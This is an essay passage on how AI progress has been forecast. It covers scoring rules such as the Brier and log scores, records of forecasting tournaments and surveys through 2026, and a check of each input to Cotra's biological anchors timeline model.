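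Their best example comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. Carefully built climate models gave a central 90% range for the global average temperature in 2100. The panel's experts judged that the real temperature had about a two-thirds chance of falling within that range, so they moved nearly a quarter of the probability outside it. If they are right, anyone who takes the 90% at face value should expect to lose 1.21 bits on whether the temperature lands in the range, compared with 0.92 bits for someone who says two thirds and 1 bit for someone who treats it as a coin toss.

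More detail would not necessarily have helped. Thompson and Smith warn that adding processes to a complex model can make it less accurate, because each change interacts with the rest of the model. This somewhat supports Yudkowsky's worry about readers who trust a report because it is long.

When AGI will arrive is a climate-like question. Predicting some of the models' inputs, such as yearly spending on computation, is closer to a weather-like question, but we can't tell from accurate spending forecasts whether the model has left out something that affects how spending leads to AGI.

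### How far the argument reaches

The pond is a single example, and people dispute whether it is typical. To generalize from it, Frigg and colleagues appeal to structural stability. Roughly, a system is structurally stable if a small change to its equations changes its behavior only a little. Stephen Smale proved in 1966 that some systems can't be approximated by structurally stable ones. Frigg and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to predict with a nonlinear model, one in which effects are not proportional to causes, should first argue that the model is structurally stable. They admit it is plausible, but not proved, that instability leads to misleading probabilities.

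Winsberg and Goodwin (2016), in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, replied that most of these claims are overstated and rest on an analogy with chaos that fails for much of climate science. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017), developed the mathematical side of the reply. Structural stability concerns the overall shape of a system's behavior, so we can't infer from its absence how large an error will become, or how soon. For example, a frictionless pendulum is structurally unstable, because with the slightest friction it eventually stops instead of swinging forever. Yet a forecast that ignores a little friction will still be very accurate for the next minute.

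Dethier (2021), in *Climate Models and the Irrelevance of Chaos*, argues that neither side can settle the matter without saying how precise a prediction must be and how far ahead it extends. Frigg and two co-authors had compared forecasting the climate with flawed models to predicting Mercury's path from Newton's physics, which is structurally wrong. But after a century, the error in Mercury's predicted position is about a fortieth of the apparent width of the moon. The solar system is also chaotic, but over about five million years, so the chaos hardly matters when planning an observation for next year.

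Dethier prefers to ask whether a conclusion still holds when we replace its assumptions with others that the evidence makes about as likely. Kepler's first law places the sun at one focus of each planet's elliptical orbit, and we can derive from this that gravity weakens with the square of distance. If the sun were at the center of the ellipse instead, the same derivation would show that gravity grows in proportion to distance. Seventeenth-century instruments could barely distinguish the two orbits, so the derivation was poor evidence for its conclusion, even though the conclusion was right.

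Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, rejected the criticisms by Winsberg and his co-authors, but claimed only that if a model is structurally unstable, structural error limits its ability to give probabilities fit for decisions. Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, had already noted that both sides accept structural error as a real worry in some cases and disagree mainly about how widely it applies. He points out that Smale's theorem leaves room for whole classes of stable climate models, and recommends checking that a particular prediction is stable enough for its intended use. That seems right, because the pond example shows that a tiny structural error can ruin a forecast but gives no evidence of how often this happens.

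Some forecasts of AI progress are more sensitive to small modelling errors than others. Suppose a forecaster expects a milestone after 20 more doublings of effective compute, at one doubling a year. If doublings actually take ten months, the milestone arrives in just under 17 years instead of 20. The doubling time and the waiting time are both off by a sixth. The calculation doesn't magnify small errors, so the hawkmoth effect is no reason to distrust this kind of model.

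Models in which AI speeds up its own development are more delicate. Let x stand for the level of AI capability, starting at 1, and suppose that it grows at the rate

dx/dt = xᵏ

With k = 1, growth is exponential. After one unit of time, k values of 0.9, 1 and 1.1 give an x of 2.6, 2.7 and 2.9, which noisy data would barely distinguish. After ten units, x is about 1,000 for k = 0.9 and about 22,000 for k = 1. For k = 1.1 it has become infinite, so the equation must have stopped being true before then. Someone who assumes plain exponential growth and overlooks a weak feedback could therefore match the early data almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about later dates, even though the system isn't chaotic.

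Yudkowsky's objection to biological anchors doesn't depend on any of this, because he doesn't think the report is close to right. If he is right, the model is more like the bank models with no financial sector than like the Freshman's formula, and small changes to its equations would not reveal the fault.

A less precise forecast can also do less damage when it is wrong. Frigg and colleagues note that the Freshman can safely predict that r will stay between 0 and 1, and goes wrong only when he gives probabilities for narrow bins. Cotra gave at least 10% to each of the four broad periods in her forecast. Whichever period AGI arrives in, a reader who adopted her probabilities would score no worse than −3.32, against −2 for someone who gave all four the same probability. The Freshman risked a score of −15, against −5 for equal probabilities. A reader who treated a scenario naming the month of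 each breakthrough as nearly certain would take a risk much more like the Freshman's.

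## Scoring short-range forecasts of AI progress

Nobody can yet score a forecast of when AGI will arrive, but many of the hundreds of forecasts about what AI would do within a few years have resolved. These are the closest thing in AI to the commuter's daily rain forecasts. To learn from them, we need a score that forecasters can't improve by misstating their beliefs, and a baseline to compare it with.

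### Scores that reward honest probabilities

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster expects her best score when she states the probability she actually believes. The log score is proper, but some rules that look just as sensible are not. Suppose we penalize a forecast by its distance from the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0. Someone who thinks an event has a 60% chance, and says so, expects a penalty of

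0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48

If she claims to be certain instead, she expects a penalty of only 0.40. Under this rule she should always round her forecasts to 0% or 100%, and we would never learn the probabilities she actually believed.

Squaring the distance removes the incentive to exaggerate. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed this in 1950, and the Brier score of a set of forecasts is the average of

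(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 or 0. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster who believes b and states p expects a score of b(1 − b) + (p − b)². Only the second term depends on what she says, and it is zero when she says what she believes.

The Brier and log scores are both proper, but they treat confident mistakes differently. If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it happens, both get Brier scores close to 1, the worst possible. On the log score, the first loses 6.6 bits and the second loses 13.3. The Brier score therefore penalizes forecasters less for nearly ruling out events that then happen, which matters in a field with as many surprises as AI.

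In 1973 Allan Murphy, whose terms "quality" and "value" came up earlier, showed that the Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + inherent uncertainty

To calculate calibration error and resolution, we group the forecasts by their stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability in each group and how often the events in that group happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, and is unrelated to a question "resolving". A prompt for language models in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) describes resolution as giving higher probabilities to events that occur than to events that don't. Inherent uncertainty, which the forecaster can't control, is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus itself.

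Suppose a forecaster answers 100 yes-or-no questions about AI progress. She says 20% on 60 of them, and 18 of those events happen. She says 70% on the other 40, and 32 happen. Her probabilities are ten points too low in both groups, so her calibration error is 0.1², or 0.01. Half of the 100 events happened, so the inherent uncertainty is 0.25. The frequencies in her two groups were 30% and 80%, which gives a resolution of

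0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06

and a Brier score of 0.01 − 0.06 + 0.25 = 0.20.

Someone who said 50% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would have scored 0.25, because those forecasts have no resolution. Against this baseline, our forecaster's skill is 1 − 0.20/0.25, or 20%. Most of that skill came from telling likely events from unlikely ones. Adding ten points to every forecast would have improved her score only slightly, to 0.19.

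A fair test needs a baseline that was available at the time, and nobody could have known beforehand that exactly half of the events would happen. One option is Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened before. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports a comparison by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of this rule with the combined forecasts on Metaculus. Metaculus beat the rule by an average of 1.25 points over 1,373 yes-or-no questions, but by only 0.88 on the 56 questions about AI. AI may be harder to forecast than other subjects, or Metaculus may ask harder questions about it.

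Forecasts can also be well calibrated overall but biased on one subject. In October 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. According to EconoTimes' summary, *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), the forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

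### A hit rate without probabilities

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has one of the longest public records of AI forecasts. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and a year later its writers grade each one as a hit, a partial or a miss. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, they count 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if each partial counts as half a hit.

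It is hard to say whether a 48% success rate is good. Someone who bet against every prediction, and counted partials as failures, would have been right 36 times out of 69, slightly more often than the writers. The writers point out that they mostly predict unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition, so their record shouldn't be compared with a coin toss. Their success rate would show a lot of insight if events of this kind usually happen 20% of the time, but it would be poor if they usually happen 60% of the time. Nobody wrote down the chances in advance, so we can't tell which figure is closer.

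The predictions also came without probabilities, so we can't calculate the writers' calibration or skill from a list of verdicts. With the same hits and misses, their Brier score would be 0.25 if they had been 50% sure of each prediction and 0.43 if they had been 90% sure.

Grading the predictions takes judgment, and the writers grade their own, though they publish a justification for each grade. Of the ten predictions from 2025, two were hits, five were partials and three were misses, so the success rate is 20% if partials get no credit and 45% if they get half. Differences between subjects are even less certain. With half credit for partials, predictions about industry scored 75% and those about investment scored 38%, but there were only ten about industry and four about investment.

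Many of the missed predictions had the direction right but were too early. In 2023 the writers predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. They graded this as a miss in 2024, but it came true soon afterward. A forecast that spread its probability over several years would have earned some credit for this, unlike a yes-or-no prediction with a deadline.

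### The 2022 tournament

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave probabilities, which the State of AI predictions lack. The tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending just before the release of ChatGPT. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, who had records of accurate short-range forecasts, and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how participants explained their forecasts and tried to persuade one another. They could earn money for good arguments, but neither group materially changed the other's views.

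The tournament's organizers could not pay participants for correctly forecasting human extinction, so they offered prizes for persuading others, forecasting nearer events correctly and predicting what other participants would say, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

The experts may not be representative of their fields. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted by Astral Codex Ten, noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he dealt with. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* wrote that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup.

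By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results, including the probabilities that each group had assigned to four outcomes in AI. Three of these were scores on tests for language models: MATH, which consists of competition problems, MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and QuALITY, which tests comprehension of long passages. The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Converting each probability into a log score without its minus sign gives the bits of surprise:

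| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Surprise | Experts' probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 3.4 bits | 21.4% | 2.2 bits |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 3.8 bits | 25% | 2.0 bits |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 2.3 bits | 43.5% | 1.2 bits |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 5.4 bits | 8.6% | 3.5 bits |

The superforecasters gave the olympiad outcome a 2.3% chance and lost 5.4 bits when it happened, whereas a forecaster who gives an event that probability expects to lose only 0.16 bits on average. This result alone is not enough to discredit them, since events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times. On the Brier score, the two groups' olympiad forecasts look almost equally bad, at 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts. The log score separates them more clearly because the experts gave the outcome nearly four times as much probability.

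The experts' probabilities for the four outcomes, multiplied together, come to about 65 times the superforecasters'. That would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better if the outcomes were independent, but language models improved in all four areas for many of the same reasons. Someone who expected training on more computation to stop helping would have been wrong four times for one reason. If we treat the four outcomes as a single surprise of average size, the ratio in the experts' favor is only about 2.8.

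The tournament's participants also underestimated training costs. The superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, but in 2023 Astral Codex Ten cited a leak that put the cost of GPT-4 at $63 million.

Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. The two groups scored about the same over all 38 questions, so readers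 can't use the overall scores to decide which group to trust about AI.

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have ranked near the third percentile of participants. But individual participants did not beat simple algorithms that predicted no change or continued the current trend. Those algorithms are hard to beat on questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, and many of the questions were of these kinds. On the four AI outcomes, though, predicting no change would have failed completely.

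The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that these medians were more accurate than assuming no change, but no evidence that they were more accurate than extrapolating the trend. A median can't remove a mistake that most participants share, such as underestimating how fast AI will improve.

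The tournament's organizers had also hoped to find out whose views about the distant future to trust. They found that accuracy on the short-range questions was practically unrelated to how much risk people forecast by 2100.

### A survey about 2025

By the end of 2024, AI had improved much faster than the tournament's participants expected. The website AI Digest collected forecasts for 2025 from a new group of 421 people, whom it found mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, published an analysis of the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

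Almost three quarters of the participants said they had worked on or studied AI, most of them for no more than five years. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They were probably more likely than most people to overestimate AI progress.

The table compares the survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the outcomes. The "no change" column gives a baseline, which is the latest value available when the survey was open. Skill is the share of the baseline's error that the median forecast removed, so a perfect forecast would score 100%.

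| Quantity | No change | Median forecast | Outcome | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 23% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
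| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |
| Americans naming computers or technological advances as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | negative |

The median forecast beat a forecast of "no change" on all five benchmarks and on revenue. Its error on public concern, however, was about eight times that of the "no change" forecast. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents simply chose a small round number.

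Beating a "no change" forecast on a benchmark is not very impressive. The best score so far can rise but can't fall, so a forecaster only has to expect some progress without exaggerating it wildly. Continuing the trend would be a harder baseline to beat, as it was in the 2022 tournament. For revenue, that baseline would roughly match the reasoning of many respondents, who expected revenue to double or triple in a year. They started from $4.7 billion, which included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 rather than December. Even tripling the more accurate starting value of $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, far too low because revenue actually grew about 4.8 times.

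Two of the skill figures depend partly on timing. OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were answering, and the best reported scores rose from 55% to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and from 2% to about 24% on FrontierMath. The skill on SWE-bench Verified would be 73% instead of 23% if measured against the older score. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards. These errors offset each other, so the overall median came within a point of the outcome.

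The respondents did less well on questions about danger than on benchmarks. Their median probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings during 2025 were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to judge their forecasting skill. Epoch AI attributes the low weapons forecast mostly to respondents underestimating how much a model could help people with only basic training.

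About a third of the respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value. Across the seven quantities in the table, about 77% of the ranges did so, close to the intended 80%, but coverage was 87% for SWE-bench Verified and only 58% for revenue. The roughly 900 ranges were scored against just seven outcomes, so dozens of people missed at once when revenue grew unexpectedly fast. If revenue had merely tripled, the same ranges would have seemed much better calibrated.

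People who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same on the benchmark questions as those who expected them later. The later group's average was slightly higher, 0.059 against −0.014, but individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, and the difference could easily be chance. Those who expected human-level machines sooner tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. People who agree about benchmarks can still disagree about AGI. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize and has argued that AGI is decades away, disagrees with the AI 2027 co-author Eli Lifland largely about how much benchmark progress means.

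### The record by late 2026

Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which asks many of the same people for new forecasts every few months. Its second round of questions drew answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). Some of the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 have already proved too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared them with what had happened by October. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, included his own forecasts:

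| Quantity | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

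Some forecasters had been pessimistic about progress over a much longer period. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, only a quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by 2030.

The forecasts for mathematics were even worse. At the end of 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median estimate was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027, so he received a penalty of 3.8 bits.

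Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and only the leaders of AI companies tended to be slightly too optimistic. But he thinks that he and most other forecasters were right to predict no large effect on GDP or employment by now. His forecast that total revenue at the leading AI companies would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026 may be too high.

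Forecasting errors counted before a deadline will include too many underestimates, so such counts call for a little caution. If a forecaster expects a score of 30% by December and AI reaches it in April, we know in April that she was too low, but if AI is at 20% in October, we can't yet say that she was too high. The same goes for questions about when something will happen, such as the olympiad question, because they resolve early only if the event comes early. This could have inflated the number of underestimates Todd found, but it can't explain a score of 94% where he had forecast 32%. It also doesn't apply to questions whose deadline has passed, such as what share of work tasks AI would assist with by the end of 2025. Most forecasters expected 4%, and the figure was 5.7%.

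Comparing Todd's forecast with the AI Digest survey shows how much the choice of forecasters matters. Around the start of 2025, the survey's respondents expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of that year, and they were almost exactly right. Todd joined LEAP in August 2025 and forecast 32% for a date a year later, yet he was more optimistic than most of the panel. Someone who relied on the panel would have had a much worse forecast, even though the panel had more recent information.

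### Correcting for a shared bias

If forecasters keep underestimating AI, a reader may be able to correct for this by raising their numbers. In the example of the 100 questions, adding ten points to each forecast removed the calibration error. Todd did something similar with his own forecasts. In early 2025 he was unsure whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often forecast halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. He also thought of benchmark gains in percentage points, although a rise from 2% to 4% may take about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and he reports that his later forecasts were more accurate.

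A reader could have made the same kind of correction from the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in September 2025 that the tournament's participants had underestimated AI progress. Raising LEAP's forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro in response would have brought them closer to the actual results. But raising the AI Digest medians would have made the SWE-bench Verified forecast worse, since it was already too high, and any sizable increase would have made the nearly perfect FrontierMath forecast less accurate. A correction learned from one group of forecasters does not carry over to another group that already expects faster progress.

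Biases can also change over time. In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI experts when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high school history essay. Alexander graded their median answers several years later and found that they had expected six milestones too early and six too late, so there was no bias to correct. Grace repeated the survey in 2022 with the same questions and mostly different experts. This time nine milestones came earlier than the experts had predicted, and none came later. Some had already happened when the experts answered. For example, an AI program had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the 2022 experts expected that milestone in 2027.

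Alexander suggests that many experts had no detailed model and chose a number of years that sounded reasonable. If someone always says "in about six years", the date she predicts in 2022 is six years later than the one she predicted in 2016. The median date in Grace's surveys moved three years later over that period, halfway between that habit and a fixed prediction. Experts with such a habit can look well calibrated when AI progresses at the speed they expect, but their dates will be far too late if it speeds up and too early if it slows. Some AI forecasts have been too early, including Herbert Simon's chess forecast, which was off by decades.

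Before correcting a bias, a reader also has to estimate it, and errors that move together make this much harder than the number of forecasts suggests. Suppose we have n errors of the same typical size, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent errors. When ρ is zero, this is just n. When ρ is 0.5, four errors are worth 1.6 independent ones, and no number of errors is worth more than two.

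The formula applies first to people answering the same question. If the errors of any two AI Digest respondents had a correlation of 0.3, all 421 together would be as informative as about 3.3 independent forecasters. Nobody has measured this correlation, but respondents had seen the same announcements and often extrapolated the same trends, so it is probably not close to zero.

It also applies to one person answering many questions. If the questions were independent, the forecaster who was ten points too low on 100 questions could be fairly sure that her bias was real, because chance would typically shift the average gap between her forecasts and the outcomes by only about 4 points. If her errors had a correlation of 0.1, the 100 questions would give about as much information as nine independent ones. The typical shift would then be 14 points, so she could see a ten-point gap even if she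 had no lasting bias.

Many of the underestimates in these records probably have the same cause, which is that AI systems improved faster after 2022 than before. The olympiad result, the FrontierMath scores and perhaps even the revenue figures resulted partly from this faster improvement, so the underestimates are better counted as a few large surprises than as dozens of separate failures. They are good evidence that forecasters expected too little from AI between 2022 and 2026, but weaker evidence that the same forecasters will expect too little next year, especially since some have already adjusted. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes how LEAP's organizers collected revised answers to one of the panel's original questions, about AI's effect on society by 2040.

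Asking another thousand people about next year's benchmarks would do little to show whether the bias persists, because one unexpected advance could make nearly all of them wrong at once. We would learn much more by following the same panel for several more years. Progress might be slower than expected in some of those years, and we could see whether forecasters who had raised their numbers were still too low.

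## Biological anchors, checked input by input

Nobody can yet score Cotra's date for transformative AI, but we can compare most of the inputs to her model with later data. When she shared the work in *Draft report on AI timelines* in September 2020, she wrote that the numbers were "very much in flux" and that she had focused on the structure of the calculation.

### How the model gets to about 2050

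Cotra's model estimates the year when an AI project could first afford the computation to train a transformative AI system, though building the system could take longer. She called a system transformative if its copies, running in large numbers, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

To estimate how much computation the training would take, Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into making one. That could mean the computation in one childhood or in the whole of evolution, so she used six different answers, or anchors, and gave each a weight. Epoch AI's 2022 guide to the report gives these middle estimates and weights:

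| Anchor | What it counts | Operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Everything one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-like network with feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Training a brain-like network with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
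| Long horizon | Training a brain-like network with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Everything nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six anchors are much too low.

The three "horizon" anchors assume a network about as powerful as a brain. Its training computation is roughly

C = F × D × h

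where F is the number of operations the network performs while it takes in what a person takes in each second, and D is the number of training examples. The last term, h, is the effective horizon, which is how many of these seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a small change made the network better or worse. A network that predicts the next word finds out almost at once. A network learning to run a company might have to wait months. Multiplying h by a thousand multiplies the whole requirement by a thousand, and Cotra considered h her largest source of uncertainty.

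If we add the weights from the top of the table, we reach half the total in the medium-horizon row, at around 10³⁵ operations. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, or about a trillion times fewer.

Cotra expected three trends to close the gap. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025, then double about every two years until it equaled 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor.

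We can roughly reproduce her date from these numbers. She estimated that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, which would grow to 4 × 10¹⁷ by 2025. A billion-dollar training run would then buy 4 × 10²⁶ operations, equivalent to about 10²⁷ with a modest allowance for better algorithms. That would still be eight orders of magnitude short. Her three trends together multiply effective compute by about 2.5 a year, so closing the gap would take 20 more years, plus a couple more because spending would reach its cap in the early 2040s. That gives about 2047, not far from the model's median of 2052.

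### Spending and prices

*Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* judged Cotra's figure of $1 billion for 2025 too high, and by 2022 she herself thought it less likely. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, cost about $400 million to train. Cotra's figure was therefore too high by a factor of about 2.5, or one year of growth in her model. The superforecasters' median of $35 million for 2024 was below even GPT-4's training cost.

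On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander credits Cotra with more or less predicting the enormous data center construction of the past few years. That seems right up to 2025. Spending had been growing about 2.5 times a year, and she expected growth to slow to about 1.4 times a year after that. It is not yet clear whether or when such a slowdown will come.

Cotra's estimate of the price of computation had the right trend but the wrong starting point. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (August 2022), she concluded that a dollar in 2020 had bought nearly ten times as many operations as she had assumed. Hadshar lists three reasons in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Cotra had used an older chip as her reference when the newest was two to three times as powerful. She had used rental prices, although large companies pay a third to a half as much. She had also assumed that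 chips do useful work a third of the time, a share that later rose to about half.

The tenfold error moved the model's date by only about two and a half years, because effective compute that grows 2.5 times a year takes that long to grow tenfold.

### Algorithms

Cotra was much further off on algorithmic progress. Her assumption amounts to an improvement of about 30% a year, while the Epoch AI estimate that Alexander uses is about 200% a year, or a tripling.

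Cotra's main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, using the best methods of later years. By 2019, matching it took 1/44 as much computation, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. Cotra adjusted this rate downward, reasoning that researchers can optimize directly for a narrow, well-defined benchmark but not for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet.

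Alexander explains the error by arguing that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress depends heavily on the task. By the late 2010s, matching AlexNet was easy and left little to improve, while researchers at the frontier had much more room to improve. If he is right, the study would have misled Cotra even without the adjustment. With 68% instead of 30%, her model would have crossed the twelve orders of magnitude in about 24 years instead of 30.

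She gave readers some warning about this input, writing that she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress of the model's four main components. But Hadshar also quotes her description of the hardware price forecasts as "the most likely to be knowably mistaken", and those turned out fairly well. A reader in 2020 therefore had reason to distrust both inputs and no good way to tell which was worse.

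### Why a growth rate matters so much

The model divides the size of a gap by the speed at which it closes. If the gap is G orders of magnitude and effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the wait in years is

T = G / log₁₀ g

An error in the starting point, such as Cotra's price of computation, changes G by a fixed amount. An error in a growth rate accumulates every year for decades. On the logarithmic scale that matters here, tripling each year is about four times as fast as growing by 30%. For a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, starting in 2020, the formula gives these dates:

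| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6 times | 22 | 2042 |
| 5.6 times (Cotra's trends with only algorithmic progress corrected) | 16 | 2036 |
| 10.7 times (all trends as later measured) | 12 | 2032 |

The third row supports Alexander's remark that correcting one number would have brought the model close to the dates people now find plausible. It accounts for 14 of the 18 years between the first row and the last.

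He is less convincing when he treats the choice of horizon as small next to twelve orders of magnitude. The middle estimates for the short and long horizons are five orders of magnitude apart, which is nearly 13 years at Cotra's growth rate. The difference shrinks to five years only if growth is 10.7 times a year. The growth rate deserved more of her attention, partly because faster growth means that almost every other mistake in the model shifts the forecast date by less.

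The first two rows are there because people disagree about what the original models assumed. Alexander writes that Cotra and Tom Davidson, who published a successor to her model in 2023, both expected growth of 3.6 times a year. John Crox, who updated Davidson's model in 2025, writes that the original version assumed about 2.5.

The lower number comes from Davidson's default settings, in which world output grows by 3% a year, the share of it spent on computer chips by 19%, and the share of those chips used for training by about 55%. Together, these multiply physical computation by 1.9 a year. Algorithms improve by about 23% a year, which raises the multiplier to 2.3, and slow gains in hardware efficiency account for most of the rest. Cotra's own trends after 2025 also multiply to about 2.5.

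The higher number fits only the first decade of her forecast. She guessed that the largest training runs of 2020 cost between $2 million and $8 million, so reaching $1 billion in 2025 required spending to grow by a factor of 2.6 to 3.5 a year. If we include those years, her forecast averages growth by a factor of 3.2 to 3.9 a year over the 2020s. But Alexander's post also gives 3.6 as the measured growth of physical computation alone, so one of the two figures may be a mistake. For a forecast that runs to 2050, 2.5 is the better summary.

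### How fast do algorithms really improve?

The measured rate of algorithmic progress that makes Cotra look so wrong is disputed. Researchers can't observe this progress directly, so they estimate how much computation it took to reach a given level of performance in different years and attribute the decline to better methods.

One difficulty is that some methods help large models more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, a design it replaced around 2018. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation to reach a modest level of accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding level. Other changes, including later refinements to the Transformer, seemed to help models of every size equally.

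*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that if researchers had switched to Transformers in 2018 and only built larger ones afterward, the advantage over LSTMs would have kept growing. Epoch AI's method would have counted that growth as years of algorithmic progress, even though nobody had improved an algorithm. The paper estimates that, apart from the Transformer itself, better core algorithms have made training less than ten times as efficient since 2018. That is about 30% a year, the same as Cotra's assumption.

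The objection is especially relevant to Cotra's model because she estimated how much computation a transformative AI system would need with the algorithms of 2020, which already included the Transformer. Any part of the measured 200% that comes from comparing Transformers with LSTMs is a gain she had already counted.

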